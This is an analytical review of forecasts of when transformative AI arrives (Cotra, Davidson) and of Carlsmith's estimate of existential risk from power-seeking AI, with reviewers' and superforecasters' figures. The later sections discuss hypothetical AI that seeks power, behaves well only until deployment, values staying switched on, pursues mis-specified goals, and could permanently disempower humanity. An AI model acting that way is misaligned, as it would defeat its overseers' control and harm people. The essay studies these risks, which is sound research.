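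Karnofsky's figure of at least 10% now looks cautious, but the final outcome will be weak evidence of whether it was well calibrated. A forecast of exactly 10% would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, and a poor 0.81 if it has. Since he gave only a lower limit, he could claim to have been right in either case. The arrival of transformative AI also wouldn't establish how likely an accident was, which was the only probability he described in words rather than with a number.

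## Forecasting when powerful AI arrives: Open Philanthropy's reports of 2020 and 2021

A funder cannot estimate the risk from AI without some idea of when powerful AI will arrive, because the risk by any given year grows with the chance that it will have arrived by then. The date also affects which grants are worth making. Paying for doctorates makes sense if the graduates will have twenty years to work on the problem, but not if they will have one. A funder can leave most of its money invested if it expects powerful AI in 2050, but should be spending now if it expects it in 2030.

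Karnofsky's 2016 forecast rested mostly on private conversations. In the years that followed, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote out their reasoning at length, and two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, wrote reports on when transformative AI might arrive. They had no past arrivals to count, so Cotra reasoned from the human brain and Davidson from the history of other ambitious technologies. Open Philanthropy says it has no institutional view on AI, but its researchers' forecasts mattered to the whole field because it probably had most of the field's money, as the blogger Scott Alexander reckoned in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

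### The brain as a measuring stick

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) presented her forecast as unfinished and asked readers not to circulate its main graphs. She forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model performs well, and the computation required can be measured by counting arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

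Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a step-by-step guide to the method in 2022. Cotra focused on computation because it is easy to measure and may well be the main constraint on progress. Many of the algorithms behind deep learning's successes were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power.

Cotra began by estimating how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained one, so she treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing the brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had already used four methods to estimate the computing power needed to match a brain. But it isn't obvious whether the brain's training should count as one person's childhood and youth or the whole of evolution. Cotra used six hypotheses,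 which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model as powerful as the brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 65% for all three horizons |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
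| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | A model as powerful as the brain, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

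The neural network anchors carry most of the weight and need the most explaining. Cotra assumed that the model would perform about as many operations as the brain does in handling one second's worth of experience, which for a reader is three or four words. Experiments with existing networks suggested how many examples a model of that size would need. The last ingredient is the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Then

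Training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

Feedback is almost immediate when a model is trained to guess the next word, but might take months when it is trained to plan a laboratory's research. Cotra considered horizons, meaning the delay before feedback, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and named the length of the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

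For the evolution anchor, Cotra made the bold assumptions that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. She gave the lifetime anchor, at the other extreme, a weight of only 5%, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Another reason was that this anchor implied a substantial chance that a program trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft II*, would already have transformed the world.

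### From a quantity of computation to a date

Cotra then estimated when someone could first afford that much computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that the price of an operation would halve about every two and a half years, then level off once it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

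From 2025, the largest training run would become about 2.5 times bigger each year in *effective computation*, which counts operations after adjusting for how efficiently algorithms use them. This growth rate is the product of a factor of 1.41 from higher spending and factors of about 1.32 each from better hardware and better algorithms.

For each future year, Cotra calculated what share of her distribution of compute requirements fell below the largest affordable training run. That share was her probability that a transformative model had become affordable by then. Her answer can be roughly reconstructed from the middle of the distribution, which is near 10³⁵ operations, about a trillion times what training GPT-3 took. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes about 30 years from 2020.

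The full calculation gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the early probabilities were probably too high, because obstacles such as regulation might slow progress. She thought the late ones were probably too low, because researchers would have time to find other approaches.

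*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, supplied their own figures for some of the inputs to Cotra's method. With those figures, the method gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. The superforecasters evidently doubted another part of the argument, perhaps Cotra's probability distribution for the computation required or the idea that this much computation would be enough to produce transformative AI.

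### Ten years sooner

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to about 2040, with 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She did so partly because a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a tenfold error amounts to about two and a half years of growth.

A more important reason was that she had lowered her threshold for powerful AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, and scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of machine learning researchers would be enough. If people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, and automated researchers made the field move ten times faster, it would take one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller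 model than automating all of them, and she thought AI development was unusually well suited to training with quick feedback.

One revision instead moved Cotra's forecast later. In 2022 DeepMind found that AI companies had been training models that were too large on too little data, and that a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same budget. But Cotra's method bases the size of the model on the brain, so the finding only increased the amount of data that a model of that size would need. Readers asked in the comments why a more efficient way of training should delay the forecast.

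Cotra acknowledged pressures that could bias her forecast in either direction. A large revision would make her earlier judgement look bad, which gave her a reason to revise too slowly. But most of her friends expected powerful AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

### Does the brain carry any information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the use of biological anchors altogether, and Alexander's 2022 essay sets out his main objections. Yudkowsky thought the amount of computation in a brain doesn't help predict how much a quite different machine would need. He also expected progress to come from unpredictable changes of approach, which Cotra left out by assuming that algorithms improve smoothly. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at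 any price, and many people could twenty years later, but it would be strange to call this a gain in efficiency.

Yudkowsky went on to argue that Cotra's date was too late, not just uncertain. He reasoned that deep learning would either succeed early or need until the 2050s, and that in the second case researchers would probably find something better in the meantime. This is a good argument against treating 2050 as the middle of the range, but it doesn't yield another date, and someone could have used it in 1970 to move any forecast of the time earlier.

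Karnofsky replied to sceptics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the particular criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. On this reading, the brute-force route sets a rough upper limit on how long AI will take. If blind evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computation, engineers with the same amount should be able to do so too. A funder can infer that AI probably won't arrive much later than the limit, but not how much sooner it might arrive, which was Yudkowsky's complaint.

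Other defenders valued the framework more than the figures. A reader of Cotra's draft compared the framework to a climate model rather than a line drawn through past temperatures, and noted that anyone who disagreed with an input could replace it. That makes it easier to see where people disagree. But if reasonable people can choose inputs that give 2030 or 2050, the framework alone is no reason to prefer either date.

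### Sixty-four years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) without using comparisons with the brain. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money, a somewhat different target from Cotra's. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched AI as a field, and who has since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that no one has yet built AGI. He then asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036.

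Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed for someone who knows only that the sun has risen N days in a row. That person should put the chance of another sunrise at (N + 1)/(N + 2). Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial. After 64 failures by 2020, the rule gives a 1-in-66 chance of success in the next year and about 20% over the 16 years to 2036.

In 1956, the rule would have given implausibly high chances of AGI, 50% in the first year of trying and 91% within ten years. Treating each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the ten-year figure to 99%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

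Davidson therefore let the user choose p, the probability of success in the first year. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures reduce that probability, it falls to 1/(1/p + n) after n failures. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is then

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

For n = 64 and m = 16, a p of 1/2 gives Laplace's 20%, 1/100 gives 9%, 1/300 gives 4% and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. Even a p of 1 gives only 16/80, so the answer can be anything from almost zero to 20%, depending on p.

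If p is 1/300, the 64 failures reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concluded that the lack of success so far is weak evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by then much below 5% must have thought from the beginning that developing it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

He chose p by looking at reference classes. One was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 examples had a median time to completion of 75 years. Another was technologies that transformed work and society, which are much rarer. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, but called all the arguments for it fairly weak and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Changing p by a factor of three would lower the 4% to less than 2%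 or raise it to 9%.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, thought it made no sense to speak of a first trial, let alone give it a probability. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection and argued that people can use the formula without believing that AI research really is a series of lottery draws, because other mathematical forms give similar answers from similar inputs. That is a fair defence of the formula, but p is still a guess.

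He also tried defining a trial as a given percentage increase in research effort, or in the computation behind the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so more trials fit into the years before 2036, and the central estimate rose from 4% to 8% using research effort and 15% using computation. Davidson combined these versions with weights he set by intuition, including 10% for AGI being impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

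Open Philanthropy researchers published these two very different forecasts within about six months of each other. In Epoch AI's later comparison, Cotra's method gives a 47% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100, while Davidson's gives 11% and 20%. If powerful AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe, the risk by 2050 is 4.7% on Cotra's figures and 1.1% on Davidson's.

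Davidson called his result only a prior, and later events have shown how much it needs updating. By the end of 2026, the isolated forecaster will have counted 70 failures, with ten years left until 2036. With p at 1/300, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though the field has just made the fastest progress in its history. Davidson had warned that his framework leaves out evidence of how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but today it probably makes them too low.

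### What happened to the inputs

Because Cotra's forecast has many measurable parts, people can compare it with events long before 2050. In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to check Davidson's later forecast, which shared many of Cotra's inputs. Alexander (2026) used Crox's figures to judge Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Alexander thinks Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, which is impressive for a forecast made before the boom in data centres. But algorithms improved much faster than she expected. Her assumption amounts to efficiency growth of about 30% a year, while Epoch estimates 200%. Over six years, efficiency would grow about 5-fold at her rate and about 700-fold at Epoch's.

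Companies also lengthened their training runs, which Cotra hadn't modelled. Altogether, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected a factor of 3.6, and the long-run rates in Cotra's report give an even lower figure when multiplied together.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had retrained image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest took 44 times fewer operations to train than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years because, she reasoned, researchers could optimize directly for a simple, well-defined test but not yet for a transformative model.

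That adjustment was reasonable but turned out to be in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, with the hard ones improving faster.

In the rough calculation from earlier, growth of 2.5 times a year covers twelve factors of ten by about 2050. Using the study's 16 months instead of Cotra's figure gives 2044. Replacing only the rate for algorithms with Epoch's gives 2036, and using the full rate of 10.7 times a year gives 2032. Crox's more careful rerun of Davidson's later forecast gave 2030.

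Cotra herself wrote that she had done very little research on algorithms and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her forecast. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist quoted that admission as a reason for doubt, although his main objection concerned hardware. In August 2022 a reader asked her whether she still believed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster. He added that she should have given ranges rather than single values for algorithms and prices.

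### The method or the numbers

Alexander blames the forecast's error on its inputs. He thinks that because correcting one or two of them could have made it roughly right, it counts in favour of forecasting. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects to the method. It argues that averaging several estimates reduces error only if each has some connection with reality, and that a report which counts the operations of nematodes has lost that connection. Alexander defends the extreme anchors by saying that they cancel out, leaving the most plausible one near the middle. *Contra* replies that this is no reason to trust a forecast, and compares the report to an economist's growth forecast that allows for the return of Christ at one end and helpful aliens at the other.

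They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's change of approach has happened. Since 2024, AI companies have improved their models a great deal by letting them reason at length before answering. *Contra* counts this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, while Alexander considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter under *Contra* estimated that it was equivalent to about two years of progress. That would explain a small part of a gap of roughly twenty years, and the rate of algorithmic progress explains much more of it.

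Neither side can claim that events have tested the anchors, because nobody has trained a transformative model and so nobody knows how much computation one needs. The forecast of what people can afford has been checked against data, and its inputs were wrong but could be corrected. Alexander finds the corrected date of 2030 credible because it matches what people in the field now expect, but they could all be wrong. Cotra's date of 2050 hasn't strictly been disproved yet either.

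Faster growth makes the dispute over anchors less important, but only while the growth continues. A thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by seven or eight years if growth is 2.5 times a year, but by only three if it is 10.7 times. Cotra expected spending to become hard to increase once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. If growth slows before anyone has built transformative AI, the size of the requirement will matter a great deal again, and nothing learned since 2020 has settled how large it is.

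Hobbhahn identified the clearest flaw in the method. Cotra spread her uncertainty about the computation required over thirteen orders of magnitude but allowed almost none in the rate of progress, which did more to determine the median. As a result, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now treat as central. The method also involved so many free choices that it is hard to rule out that some were made to reach a comfortable conclusion. One commenter under *Contra* suspected this, saying that a bureaucracy can easily get a long technical report whose conclusion doesn't shock it. There is no direct evidence of this, but Cotra did write that there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment for algorithms.

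It is harder to say how much harm the error did. *Contra* supposes that the report made policies worse but doesn't name a grant that would have been decided differently. When Cotra brought her median forward by ten years, she noted that in theory Open Philanthropy should now favour AI over causes such as pandemics. In practice the change made little difference to the budget, because the organisation already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff could find and evaluate grants for. She expected the main effect to be that she would be less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people.

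### Dates on offer in 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, reviews current forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Prediction markets and forecasts based on computation now centre on the 2030s, while the median answer in the latest large survey of AI researchers is 2047. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

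Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from different methods all moving towards earlier dates, though these methods are not as independent as they suggest. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's later forecast and one from Epoch AI both took their training requirement from Cotra's method and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, according to the same source, each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, using much simpler methods. Their predictions may prove closer than Cotra's 2050, but two successful guesses would be little help in identifying the next one. Sarma and colleagues note that the field still has no resolved forecasts for judging anyone's calibration.

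## Breaking the risk into steps: Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Cotra and Davidson forecast when powerful AI might arrive, but a funder also needs to know how likely it is to do harm. Karnofsky answered that question in 2016, but his wording could describe either a tiny risk or a serious one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) gave a numerical answer. Carlsmith, who had already estimated the computing power of the brain for Open Philanthropy, split one route to existential catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070.

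Carlsmith's report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand fairly accurately what they could gain by having power over people. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

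Such a system might seek power even if its makers never wanted it to. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or buy more computers. The idea that a few things, such as money and staying switched on, are useful for many different goals is called *instrumental convergence*. Carlsmith thought power-seeking made AI different from other dangerous technologies. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, isn't trying to spread.

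Designers may also fail to give a system the goal they had in mind. In one experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained a program to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept collecting them even where there were no monsters.

### Six premises

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows the chance that a premise and all those before it are true.

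| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
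| This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his 65% for the first premise on his view of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research, so errors in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive carry over into his result. His main doubt about incentives was that collections of specialised programs might do the work just as well without planning.

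Carlsmith found the third premise the hardest to judge. Researchers can check how a system behaves in training but can't directly see or control its objectives, and a system might behave well only until people start using it. But researchers would have decades to work on the problem, and ordinary testing should expose many failures early. Companies would also have good reasons not to release a product that might act against them.

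A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller incidents to come first as warnings, so damage on this scale would mean that people had not responded well enough to them. But he gave the fifth premise only 40%, because losing a trillion dollars is still very far from losing control of the world, and governments might well act before that happened. He said he had thought little about the sixth premise.

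Carlsmith added perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises. When he tried low and high probabilities for each premise, the results ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

### From 5% to more than 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't explain the change or publish new figures for the premises. If he had kept his other figures and become certain that APS systems would be possible by 2070, the product would have risen only to 7.9%. If he had also become certain about the incentives, it would have risen to 9.9%. Faster progress in AI can therefore hardly explain the whole revision, and he had probably also become more worried about a later premise or about scenarios the six premises don't cover.

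In an essay the following year, Carlsmith described a change in how he thought about the risk, though he didn't connect it with the revision. He had long accepted the arguments without feeling that the risk was real, and had treated this gut scepticism as evidence. Then he tried the latest language models and was shaken, although he had expected this kind of progress. He concluded that his gut feeling hadn't reflected things he already knew, and gave it less weight.

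The essay also says that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. If someone puts a risk at 5% but thinks there is a 60% chance they will later put it at 10%, their expected future estimate is at least 6%, so they should raise their estimate to at least 6% now. Carlsmith's doubling was consistent with this rule, provided that he had not expected it.

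As of 2026, Carlsmith's probabilities for his first two premises look low. AI companies compete to sell systems that plan and act for their users, though whether any of these systems fully meets his definition is debatable. A funder who treats both premises as certain and accepts his original figures for the rest would put the risk at about 10%. The AI incidents of 2026 are evidence about the later premises.

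### A four-million-fold disagreement

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and Carlsmith published the reviews and probabilities of the twelve who consented to publication. The lowest probability was 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, from David Thorstad, the philosopher who later wrote about mistakes in the mathematics of existential risk. The highest was over 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median was just under 3%, but a few very high estimates pulled the mean up to about 17%.

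A second group, superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment, later answered the same questions. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy paid for it after FTX collapsed. The superforecasters first wrote reviews in isolation, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their median forecast for the whole argument was 1%.

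The table compares the superforecasters and Carlsmith with four of the reviewers: Thorstad, the philosopher David Wallace, and the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Harder to make safe | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
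| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The separate steps are more informative than the totals. Wallace's total is lower than Carlsmith's mainly because he doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. If someone can, his other answers imply a risk of about 17%, compared with about 8% for Carlsmith. A funder who consulted both men would want to know this before APS systems arrived.

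Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of two answers, 0.1% on the third premise and 0.5% on the fifth. He wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that AI could disempower humanity permanently. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) develops the first objection, arguing that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defences establishes it. For example, showing that money would help an AI prove theorems does not show that the AI would try to take over the world to get it.

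This doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes earlier criticisms by Thorstad and another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, as mainly negative, because they identify a lack of support for the claim that AI would seek power but don't offer comprehensive arguments against it. If every known argument for a claim fails, the claim is as likely as it was before anyone made the arguments. To be 99.9% sure that safe systems won't be much harder to build, someone needs a positive reason to expect the problem to be easy. Bales and colleagues fairly complain that both sides tend to discuss goals in general, when the danger depends on the particular goals that future systems will have.

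The superforecasters rated the first three premises as more likely than Carlsmith did. But they disagreed with him about what would happen once dangerous systems were in use, especially about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the loss of human control. They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. That depends largely on what makes the future valuable, and skill at predicting events such as elections doesn't help much in judging it. Replacing their 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would more than double the product of their medians.

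Their answers to other questions are hard to reconcile with these. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would exist by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would. If AGI did arrive by then, they gave a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2070 alone. The later deadline for the catastrophe may explain why this is higher than their 1% estimate.

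Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower estimates, but not far. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how well their record on short-range questions carried over to 2070. He also already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. Still, he reasoned that higher estimates would have made him more confident, so lower ones should make him less confident.

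### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Soares thought the six-part structure itself was a mistake. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for the habit of making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages. Carlsmith discussed three ways this fallacy might have affected his own estimate.

People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and this matters more with each added step. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a six-step argument a probability above 53%, or a ten-step argument one above 35%, even if every step is practically certain.

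They may also judge a later step without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The fifth premise concerns a world where companies have released dangerous systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world are probably worse at handling AI than people in ours, so they should also be less likely to stop the next disaster. A forecaster who forgets this will expect too competent a response.

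Finally, the catastrophe might happen in some other way. People could build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith accepted that this made his 5% a lower limit. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said he doubted that such scenarios made up more than about half the risk, so they would at most double his figure.

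In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could equally ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Survival, rather than catastrophe, then has many conditions: the technical problem must be solvable, the leading company must solve it, and all its rivals must use the solution. Soares made a similar point and used only three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. A consistent forecaster would get the same answer from either framing, but for almost everyone the choice affects the estimate.

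Rob Bensinger, also of the Institute, objected to the result more than the method. A 5% risk means being 95% sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was very confident. He asked what the world would have to look like for Carlsmith to give a higher figure. Carlsmith answered that he would be more worried if a body of experts as established as climate scientists had reached a much higher estimate with equally good models, or if people with a record of predicting catastrophes decades ahead were predicting this one. He also imagined a man called Bob who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Bob may be right this time, and the world would look the same today if he were, but betting against him would still be sensible.

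Carlsmith checked for bias by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a weak test, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

When other people estimated both the overall risk and the separate steps, the steps multiplied to a lower figure. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest in 2022, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps similar to Carlsmith's. He also asked them directly for the probability that an out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe if someone built one. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while the average answers to the separate steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the direct answer averaged 39.1% and the steps multiplied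 to 29.6%. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians for the steps multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall figure.

Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from the arithmetic of medians, which can produce a gap even when each person's estimates are consistent. Suppose three people judge two steps. One says 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Two of them put the overall probability at 9%, so that is the median. But the median for each step is 10%, and these multiply to 1%.

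In all of these comparisons, multiplying gives a lower figure than estimating the risk directly. The direct estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, since people may overestimate dramatic events when asked about them in one go. The difference between the methods also looks small next to the disagreement between reviewers. It is a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 for Bates's respondents and Kokotajlo, and at most 5 for the superforecasters, while Thorstad and Soares differ by a factor of about four million. Carlsmith was probably right that people who rejected his answer mostly disagreed with him about AI, not about whether to multiply.

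### Or too large?

Other critics thought laying out a story step by step made it too convincing. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. For example, a flood caused by an earthquake that breaks a dam can seem more likely than a flood from any cause, even though the second category includes the first.

One commenter on the draft argued that most events as specific as AI outmanoeuvring and disempowering humanity don't happen. In the commenter's view, people consider this one only because of a particular argument, so its probability depends on how likely that argument is to be right, and the argument is "a brittle and conjunctive thing". Carlsmith shared the worry. The scenario felt to him like one very specific way for things to go, and he thought such visions of the future were usually wrong. Also, most of his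 friends and colleagues already took the risk seriously. He had tried to allow for all this in his probabilities but couldn't say by how much.

He defended the method by arguing that a single overall guess depends on the same conditions but can hide them. Someone who says "10%" has still assumed that companies will build the systems and that nobody will stop them in time. Another commenter, with forecasting experience, said that people tend to overestimate the chance of events in world politics, such as a border clash leading to war. Asking what would have to happen in between usually lowers the estimate and improves it.

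Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, was uneasy about people who conclude only that decomposition must be biased when it gives low numbers. The numbers may also be low because the catastrophe needs several things to go wrong. Sempere would give some weight to both explanations but leaned towards the second.

A lack of information can also raise estimates. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues that the least understood risks tend to get the largest estimates, because closer study usually lowers those estimates. Suppose someone lists 100 strange threats to humanity. One is certain to kill everyone, and each of the others has a 1% chance of doing so. Before any investigation, each threat deserves a probability of about 2%. Investigation will halve that figure for 99 of them. The 2% was the right estimate given what was known,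 but a funder who holds many such estimates should expect most of them to fall, and may do well to pay for the investigation first.

### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Carlsmith gave one probability for each premise, although he felt unsure of all of them. Bates tried to account for this uncertainty. He looked for published models that gave a probability to every step towards an AI catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's report and ten of its reviews. He therefore kept Carlsmith's structure, adapted it to the contest's question and took the probabilities from his own survey. His method draws an answer for each step from the range that respondents gave, multiplies the answers and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible risks. His headline estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

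A simpler case shows how an average of around 20% in a survey can turn into 1.6%. Suppose that a catastrophe needs three steps, and that each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
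| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, the same as if each of the three steps had a 50% chance. Yet the risk is 0.9% or less in half of the eight combinations and above the mean in only one, because the total is high only when all three steps are high. This is what Bates meant by saying that averages mislead.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. They might instead all depend on one thing, such as how competent the world is at handling AI. If each step has a 10% chance in a competent world and a 90% chance in an incompetent one, and the two worlds are equally likely, the risk is either 0.1% or 72.9%. The mean is 36.5%, nearly three times the figure for independent steps. Carlsmith's worry about failing to condition on earlier steps is the same problem. The first step has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, the world is probably the incompetent one, so a forecaster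 should raise the second step from 50% to 82%, and if that happens too, the third to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% also gives 36.5%.

Bates's result also depends on treating the steps as independent. Forecasters tend to be optimistic or pessimistic across all the steps, as Lifland and Kokotajlo were, but drawing an estimate for each step separately can combine one person's optimism with another's pessimism. This produces fewer very high overall estimates than the forecasters themselves would give. Bates accepted that his results hold only under quite specific assumptions about how the steps fit together.

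The 1.6% is also an unusual kind of average, the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, one turns each probability into odds, averages the logarithms of the odds and turns the result back into a probability. In the example with independent steps, this gives 3.2% instead of 12.5%. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulated forecasts is about 9.7%.

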